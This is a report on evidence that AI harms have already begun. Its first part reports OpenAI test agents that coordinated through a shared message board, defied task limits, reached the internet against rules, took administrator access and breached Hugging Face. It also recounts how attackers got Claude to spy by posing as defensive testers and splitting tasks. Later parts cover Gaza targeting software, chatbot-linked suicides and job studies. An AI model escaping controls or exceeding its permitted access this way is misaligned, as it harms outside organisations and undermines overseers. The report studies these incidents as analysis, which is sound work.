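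Their terms also excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR considers both part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months.

Both companies corrected parts of what they had said about the incident during the summer. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes an edit that replaced a firm statement about answer keys with a more cautious one. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services, and that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. These corrections change the reports of how far the incident spread and what the agents obtained, but not the central finding that the agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face.

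### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had started to misbehave well before July. On 12 May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and replied with their own. By 26 May, agents had used this improvised message board to help them reach the internet, which they were forbidden to do. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

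A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the person on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. Agents kept working until 4 July, when their traffic knocked out the service they were misusing. OpenAI then found that the agents had gained administrator access. It took the service offline, blocked the known routes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to the internet.

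OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In May, people at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the company did not treat this as a danger to anyone outside until July.

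Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about its internal systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the two companies discovered that the credentials OpenAI's agents had taken matched those stolen from Hugging Face.

### Other incidents and their dates

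Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April. Someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). A May incident involving Google's Gemini and three companies was confirmed in September, and Meta made a disclosure in August. These cases are weaker evidence than the attack on Hugging Face, where outside investigators examined the agents' own records.

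The table gives the dates for 2026 and the gaps between them. Where only a month is known, the gap is a range covering every possible day in that month. A dash means there is no firm evidence for a date.

| Case | Onset | Discovery by developer | Public disclosure | Onset to discovery | Onset to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May | About 26 May | Early August | About 14 days | About 12 weeks |
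| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | 5 days, 10 days |
| Claude and three organisations | April | — | 30 July | — | 91–120 days |
| Gemini and three companies | May | — | September | — | 93–152 days |
| Meta | — | — | August | — | — |

The nine-day gap for Hugging Face is counted from the intrusion itself. It is 12 days if counted from 8 July, when the agents reached the internet during the new round of tests. OpenAI published its role one day after discovering it, so nearly all of that delay came before discovery. Staff noticed the message board within about two weeks, but the public didn't learn of it for another ten weeks, so most of that delay came after discovery. For Claude and Gemini, the total delay is three months or more, but without a date of discovery we can't tell how much came before discovery and how much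 came after.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about 16 per 100 runs. Here the total number of runs is known, whereas the company disclosures give the number of victims but not the number of tests that ended without trouble. But the institute's figure applies to the conditions of those runs, and agents' behavior depends heavily on conditions.

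### Reports from the end of the year

On 15 October, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, warned that agents run by unnamed AI developers had exceeded their tasks during research and testing. The agents read business records at real Indian organisations, including personal and confidential material. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, none of the organisations detected this or learned of it until the developers reviewed their own records and reported it. CERT-In named neither the developers nor the organisations, so companies may have already disclosed some of these cases, and adding them to the earlier total could count them twice.

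Incidents outside the laboratories are harder to classify. Spain's data protection authority reported its first breach attributed to an agent that acted on its own, altered personal data and reached invoices. The authority relied on a notice from the affected organisation and cautioned that the case needed further analysis. Eurasia Review describes an AI-run campaign in September that compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries through flaws in print-management software. It had many more victims than the attack on Hugging Face, but a human attacker chose to launch it, so the victims lost control of their computers to a person using AI as a tool.

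Two later reports may belong in either group. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described agents that reached Anthropic's systems through third-party software. If Anthropic had hired someone to test its defences, the breach would have been authorised. In December, the search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). An agent can choose its own steps while still serving the person who set its goal. To count either case as a failure of control, an investigator would need to know who started the agents and what the agents were told to do.

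### The case that control has already failed

The agents at OpenAI did more than carry out a badly worded order. Their instructions told them to use one particular flaw and warned that any other method would count as failure. They discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it. Nobody at OpenAI asked them to form a group, give one another assignments or attack Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

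In July, each of the three conditions for loss of control was present to some degree. Bengio and colleagues had written that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, and that models that tried to evade oversight usually failed in basic ways or were caught. But the July agents worked together for days, shared what they learned, and succeeded against a real company before their developer noticed. They also showed a propensity to ignore limits and obtained internet access that their environment should have denied them.

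The behaviour also does not appear to be a quirk of one experimental model. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. An OpenAI agent also bypassed the controls of an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026).

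One of the three investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Good evidence supports calling it a major warning shot. The claim that it might be the last is a prediction that more capable agents will cause irreversible damage next time, or hide well enough that nobody is warned, and the events of July cannot establish that.

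### The case that people remained in control

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to describing the attack as AI "going rogue". He told the Associated Press that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the agents followed their instructions (WTOP News, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). He is right that people are responsible. OpenAI chose the test, gave some agents impossible tasks and kept going after several warnings. Anthropic's tests reached the internet because of a configuration error. But Cools appears to be wrong about the instructions, because investigators later found that the agents knowingly broke them. OpenAI could be fully to blame for the attack and still have failed to control the agents that carried it out.

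A stronger objection is that the tests were unlike ordinary use. In the tests, models worked on hacking, some were given impossible problems, and protections that customers' versions have were removed. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

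These results come from the company whose safeguards are in question, and it produced them after it knew what to look for. Even if they are correct, a lower rate is not by itself reassuring, because it may still mean many incidents if agents are used heavily. Suppose safeguards reduced an agent's misbehavior a hundredfold, from one in every 100 test runs to one in every 10,000. A million runs with safeguards would still produce about 100 incidents. The real number could be far lower, because few customers ask an agent to solve an impossible hacking problem.

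The agents' goal also counts against the more alarming accounts. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents sought power or freedom for its own sake, rather than a passing score. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but not about what they might do for a score in a more dangerous setting.

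People regained control of the agents. OpenAI began containing them on 20 July and by 23 July reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It had overlooked one version, which it shut down on 29 July. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by switching off the models.

The attack had faded before OpenAI intervened, however. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including every coordinator the investigators identified, and the search had found little that would help fool the scorer. A limit on how long an agent can run is a form of human control, and it probably helped here. But stopping attacks was not its purpose, and longer runs would have given the agents more time before anyone noticed.

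### What the incidents support

The small-scale reading has good support. AI systems caused a real intrusion at Hugging Face, against their instructions. On Apollo Research's proposed three-step scale, the attack falls between a deviation and the more severe bounded loss of control. Its known damage was modest compared with a mass casualty event or the failure of a power grid. But the agents were difficult to interrupt, since OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July held for only about two days. No case known to have come from developers' own tests meets the strict definition of loss of control.

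The process reading has weaker support, although one failure did make the next more likely in two ways during the July events. Agents that helped create the new message board on 8 July had been in training while the earlier one was available, so they may have learned from it. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. In both cases damage persisted from one episode to the next, which a chain leading to catastrophe would require.

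OpenAI then stopped the process by rebuilding the affected systems and ending work on the model, including training on models derived from it. Developers ran more agents in 2026 and began searching their records for misbehaviour, so a growing list of incidents elsewhere does not show that the process has resumed. Repeating a test like the UK institute's under fixed conditions as models improve would provide better evidence. If the rate of unsanctioned actions rose and people took longer to stop the agents in each successive test, it would be much more credible that such a process is under way.

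These cases give almost no support to the view that the worst harm from AI is already here. The known damage is mainly stolen credentials, copied code and exposed records, which is serious for the organisations affected but small compared with many other harms that people attribute to AI. The incidents matter mostly for what they suggest about more capable systems.

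## Has AI already killed people or been used as a weapon?

The Israeli and American militaries have used AI to help choose targets in recent wars, and a state-backed group has used an AI agent for espionage. No biological, chemical or nuclear attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known. Several families say that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. It is harder to say how many deaths AI has caused, because that requires knowing which deaths would not have happened without it.

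### Lavender and the bombing of Gaza

The most serious allegation that AI has helped to kill people concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war described a program called Lavender that gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar features, such as patterns of communication. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

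According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered his family's home, which they then bombed.

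If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. This figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list and many of the dead were relatives or neighbours who were never on it. The error rate may have been higher than 10% at times. One officer said that they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that the program began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers under broader definitions of a Hamas operative.

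The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must examine every target independently. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that Fortune could not verify the anonymous officers' accounts.

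Later reporting supports parts of both versions. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It presents Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants, much as the military does. But three officers said that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him, and at least eight said that units differed in how much they checked. The military replied that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

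There is good evidence that Lavender existed and that some units barely checked its output. Nobody outside the military can say how many people died as a result. Human Rights Watch (2024) called for impartial investigations into whether, and how far, Israel's digital tools had unlawfully contributed to civilian deaths. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, noted that Israel had still given outsiders no access to the systems.

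The Times also found a cause of civilian deaths unrelated to software. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, Israel's military leaders issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. The conflict monitor Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

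That order came about two weeks before the army gave its blanket approval to Lavender's list. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. If both dates are right, much of that bombing happened before officers were free to use the list unchecked. Another source puts the peak later, saying tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the military's records, and the number of deaths traceable to Lavender depends heavily on which is correct.

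### The war with Iran

Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the US military used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Anthropic's Claude was among the tools that sifted intelligence and flagged possible targets for commanders. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed the use through two sources, but the Pentagon had not said at the time exactly how it was using Claude.

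Critics soon blamed AI for the worst known mistake of that war, a US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed more than 150 people. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign instead blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Preliminary findings described by Military Times suggest that the military took the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. The US had not said whether a person verified the target.

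AI could have contributed even if the mistake was in the old intelligence. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using software that generated hundreds of strike coordinates. At that pace, officers have less time to notice that a building has become a school. The suspicion is reasonable, but a slower, manual process using the same outdated file might have led to the same strike.

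The false alarm that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship is a clearer case of AI error. CNN first reported it on 18 September 2026, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo list, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts to reach a false conclusion.

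The analyst then used AI again to put the findings, including the error AI had produced, into the standard format of an intelligence report. This hid the error's origin. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents that look like this.

Fewer sources support the most dramatic details. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* cites four of CNN's anonymous sources for the move to intercept the ship, but only two for the preparations to board it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

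Hayes (2026), in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, writes that a war almost began because "a machine was wrong, and human beings believed it." Good evidence supports her claim that people believed a machine's error, a danger that does not require any AI system to disobey. Her claim that a war almost began rests on the judgement of one anonymous source. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to fighting, but governments have often contained worse confrontations. Chatbots have reportedly made similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. That claim also comes from a single source, but if true it may matter more, because a check that caught one false report at the last minute may not catch the next.

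### Chatbots, suicide and delusions

Megan Garcia's son was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had been a heavy user of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. That October, his mother sued the company and Google for wrongful death. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide in her case whether the chatbot caused his death.

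The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of ChatGPT's messages could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous encouragement in another.

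Journalists and psychiatrists have also described people whose chatbots agreed with their delusions and helped to elaborate them. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a man in Connecticut had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT repeatedly endorsed his paranoid beliefs, including suspicions about her. One plausible explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. A chatbot may therefore accept each new claim and build on it, when a friend who heard the same beliefs every night would probably become alarmed. But psychosis can also lead someone to spend whole nights talking to a chatbot, so heavy use before a crisis does not show that the chatbot started it.

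The first warnings came long before these cases. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote in 1976 that short exposure to a simple program could induce delusional thinking in ordinary people. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that the new generation of chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The first widely reported death had appeared in the Belgian newspaper La Libre that March, when it described a man who had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot about climate change. If the chatbot did contribute to his death, such deaths began no later than March 2023, and earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

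In October 2025, 31 months after the Belgian report, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. This appears to be the first such estimate by a major chatbot company.

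### Why OpenAI's estimates are not a count of deaths

Such conversations are rare, which makes them hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who have no suicidal plans, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million people, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. OpenAI cautioned that its figures might change significantly as its methods improved. Adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

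Even a perfect count of the people who bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT would not measure how the conversation changes what they do next, which is what matters. Many would have had those thoughts anyway, and some may type them to a chatbot because they cannot say them to anyone else.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of those 1.2 million people would die by suicide within a year if ChatGPT did not exist. If ChatGPT dissuades 150 of them but leads 100 other people to kill themselves, 950 people die. If it dissuades 100 and leads 150 others to kill themselves, 1,050 die. OpenAI would report the same 0.15% in both cases, although ChatGPT lowers the number of deaths by 50 in the first and raises it by 50 in the second. It causes at least 100 deaths in either case.

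Researchers would learn more by comparing outcomes. For example, if a company introduced a new safeguard in some regions several months before others, researchers could check whether suicides and hospital admissions fell first in those regions. The effect might still be too small to detect, because suicide has many other causes.

### Weapons of mass death

Known attacks in which AI helped the attacker have been much smaller than the ones people fear. In January 2025 a soldier shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, causing minor injuries to seven bystanders. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet. If so, he might have been able to carry out the attack without it.

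No AI-assisted biological attack is known. This could be because AI gives little practical help, few people want to carry out an attack, or safeguards have worked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. To reach the main goal, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

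Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

The trial was too small to support a firmer conclusion, because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks afterwards in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with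 AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But they often struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

These results are evidence against the idea that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. They are weaker evidence about the danger now, because AI companies have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The models ran without the safety filters meant to block dangerous biological questions, so they were more helpful than the public versions. Participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, which an attacker would find difficult. But all of them were novices, and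 a trained biologist might get more out of the same models. While the trial was running, OpenAI gave one of its products a precautionary "High" rating in biology.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Hackers have already used AI as a weapon. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. It got Claude to comply by telling it that the work was defensive testing for a security company, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

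Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decisions in each attack. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and disclosed it about two months later. Its account is the main evidence, and some outside security researchers complained that the account lacked the technical detail they needed to verify it.

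In this campaign Claude acted as the attackers directed, unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, which broke their instructions. The espionage was therefore deliberate misuse, and it has no known connection to any death. It shows that a capable attacker can hand most of an intrusion to an AI agent. An attack on a hospital or a power station would use many of the same skills, but spies usually want to remain unnoticed, and breaking into a network does not by itself enable an attacker to cause physical damage.

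### When a death counts against AI

The number of deaths AI has caused in a given setting is the number that occurred minus the number that would have occurred without AI. Nobody can observe the second number, so investigators have to estimate it.

In war, AI and human orders can multiply each other's effects. Suppose an army can find 100 targets a week by hand and 400 with AI, and each strike kills an average of two people under strict rules and six under loose ones.

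| | Strict rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found by hand | 200 deaths | 600 deaths |
| Targets found with AI | 800 deaths | 2,400 deaths |

An army that adopts both the AI and the loose rules kills 2,400 people a week. It would have killed 600 without the AI and 800 without the loose rules, so the AI accounts for 1,800 deaths and the rules for 1,600. These add up to 3,400, more than the 2,400 who died, because many of them would have lived if either one had been absent. Critics who blame Lavender and critics who blame the order of 7 October may therefore both be right about the same deaths.

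This invented army resembles the one the Times describes. Israeli officers used up much of their list of vetted targets within days, and automated tools helped them find new ones far faster than they could by hand. IEMed concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it. Any such calculation is least certain about what the army would have done without the tools. It might have made fewer strikes, or it might have bombed whole districts with even less information. An officer quoted by +972 Magazine said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend.

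The clearest deaths to attribute to Lavender would be those of people killed because it mistook them for militants. For example, the officers said that Hamas members sometimes passed their phones to a son or brother, who then became the target. A fair assessment would still compare these mistakes with those human analysts would have made at the same task, but nobody has published that error rate.

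Chatbot deaths are different because neither OpenAI nor Character.AI wanted any user to die, whereas military commanders intend to kill and AI may help them do it faster. Investigators can read exactly what a chatbot wrote, but they cannot tell from the chat records whether a distressed teenager would have survived without it. Researchers could in principle estimate the effect of chatbots across millions of users by comparing similar groups. They cannot do this for Gaza because there is no comparable war without AI, but the military's records could show why a particular name came up and who approved the strike.

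Under this standard, investigators must also subtract the lives that AI saves. A chatbot that prevents more suicides than it causes has a negative net death toll, and any civilians spared by a targeting system would be subtracted in the same way. The net toll matters when deciding whether a product should exist, but it does not excuse the company for the deaths its product caused, just as a surgeon's successful operations do not excuse a fatal mistake.

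AI can contribute to deaths even when humans are responsible for them. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a Human Rights Watch researcher said that how people use the Israeli tools comes down to "human decisions". The people who made those decisions should answer for the deaths, but the tools may still have made many more of them possible. One of the harms people fear most is mass death from weapons aimed using AI. If the Israeli officers' accounts are accurate, that harm has already happened in Gaza, and The Nation is right to treat it as present. The Israeli military denies that this happened and holds the records that could confirm it.

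## Have jobs, politics and human judgement already been damaged?

Much of the damage that people fear AI will do to work, self-government and thinking has no single victim or date, unlike a bombing or a suicide. A graduate who never gets an interview cannot tell whether AI is the reason. A company that decides not to advertise a job has no incident to report, so incident databases, which also miss much else, don't record the lost job.

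Gradual harm of this kind shows up only in statistics, and a decline alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. If the number of young programmers falls by 10%, the cause may be AI or a general cut in hiring. Researchers therefore need to compare programmers with people in the same economy whose work AI affects less. If the number of young electricians also falls by 10%, AI probably had little to do with the decline. If it rises, something affected programmers in particular, though it could still be something other than AI.

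### The 19% gap

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main figures cover a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Economists call the occupations at the top "exposed", which here describes the tasks in a job, not how much anyone uses AI.

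They found no mass unemployment. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. The two exposed groups now have 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, since departures from exposed jobs did not rise.

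The figure compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in others, so it is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Of every 100 workers in this age group in 2022, about 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 were in others. By June 2026, those numbers were roughly 51 and 47, so the total fell by only two. The gap may also overstate the loss of jobs. If a woman who would have become a programmer becomes an electrician instead, the exposed group has one fewer worker and the comparison group has one more, but she still has a job.

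The best evidence that AI is involved comes from records of what people ask Claude to do. In jobs where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, employment of the youngest workers fell, and this pattern weakened steadily with age. There was no similar fall in jobs where people used it mainly as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report results that weaken the case. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and when they allow for this, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18 percentage points to about 9. The smaller number is the better estimate of AI's effect if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, allowing for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

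The gap between the most and least exposed groups is also much smaller in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, which is compatible with no difference. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services but different results for education, health and public administration. ADP's payroll sample overrepresents large firms, so it may miss some young people who found similar work at smaller ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused.

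### Why graduate unemployment did not jump

If young people are being shut out of office work, more of them should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the monthly survey used to calculate the official American unemployment rate. They chose June, July and August 2026 because graduate unemployment is especially high in summer, and because they thought 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

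Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase for 2026.

This result and the 19% gap can both be correct, because a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a café counts as employed, even though the loss may affect her for years. Unemployment may also have risen by too little for a household survey to detect. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) did find that unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates of all ages in more exposed occupations, even as the number of graduates working in those occupations grew. The survey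 assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so the estimate leaves out anyone still looking for a first job.

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*. They counted job advertisements that ask for such skills. Their finding suggests that employers now expect more of beginners, which can hurt young people even if no software has taken over their tasks.

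### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies have attributed the effects of working from home to AI. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, who can also see whether the work is going well. Remote work makes supervision harder and learning slower, so firms have less reason to hire beginners, who need both.

The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to largely the same jobs. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed each factor separately, much higher AI exposure and much more remote work each predicted a fall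 of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allowed for remote work, using payroll data, but this reduced their estimate only from about 18 points to about 15. They suspect that their result differs from Lambert and Schindler's because the two studies used different data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classified hires by seniority, whereas the payroll records give workers' ages.

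The timing of the decline in junior hiring doesn't show whether AI caused it either. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. In the payroll data, though, exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and by November 2022 they had only returned to their earlier position relative to others. They then fell to about 17 points below that position. AI could have caused this later fall, but so could slow-acting damage from remote work or disrupted schooling.

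### What would decide between them

Some occupations are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, and for others the reverse is true.

| | Can be done from home | Hard to do from home |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed to AI | Software developers, technical writers | Bank tellers, receptionists, bookkeeping clerks |
| Less exposed to AI | Family therapists, lawyers, sales managers | Electricians, janitors, construction labourers |

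If AI is the main cause, young tellers and receptionists should be doing worse while young lawyers are not, and if remote work is the main cause, the reverse should be true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers did worse in occupations more exposed to AI, whether or not the jobs could be done from home. This favours AI as the explanation, but few occupations are exposed to AI and can't be done from home, or the reverse, and they had to merge groups to make the comparison.

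Better evidence would come from what individual firms did. Lambert and Schindler compared similar firms and found that those offering remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. Nobody can run the equivalent test for AI on the ADP records, because the firms are anonymous. Even if they were named, firms that buy AI early differ from those that don't, so the most convincing study would use a company that gave AI tools to some offices months before others for reasons unrelated to hiring. If junior hiring recovered at firms that call their staff back to the office, that would also support the remote-work explanation.

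Managers already say they would substitute AI for beginners. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI instead of hiring a beginner if they had a lasting need for extra capacity. Half were told that the work was standardised, and half that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. Willingness to use AI was 0.54 points lower, on a five-point scale, for the second kind of work. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, and their hiring of beginners even more. These answers are about intentions, and a manager who blames AI for a hiring freeze may have several reasons and name AI because it sounds the most respectable.

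Both explanations may be right. Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into written, self-contained tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, the two causes would multiply each other's effects, as faster targeting and looser rules did in the invented army, and the total effect could not be divided exactly between them.

Mass unemployment from AI had not begun by the middle of 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. A narrower harm to young people in occupations exposed to AI had probably begun, at least at large American firms, though AI could have caused anywhere from a little to most of it.

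### Persuasion in trials and damage to democracy

AI systems can now change people's minds better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The experiments compared AI with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the humans chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

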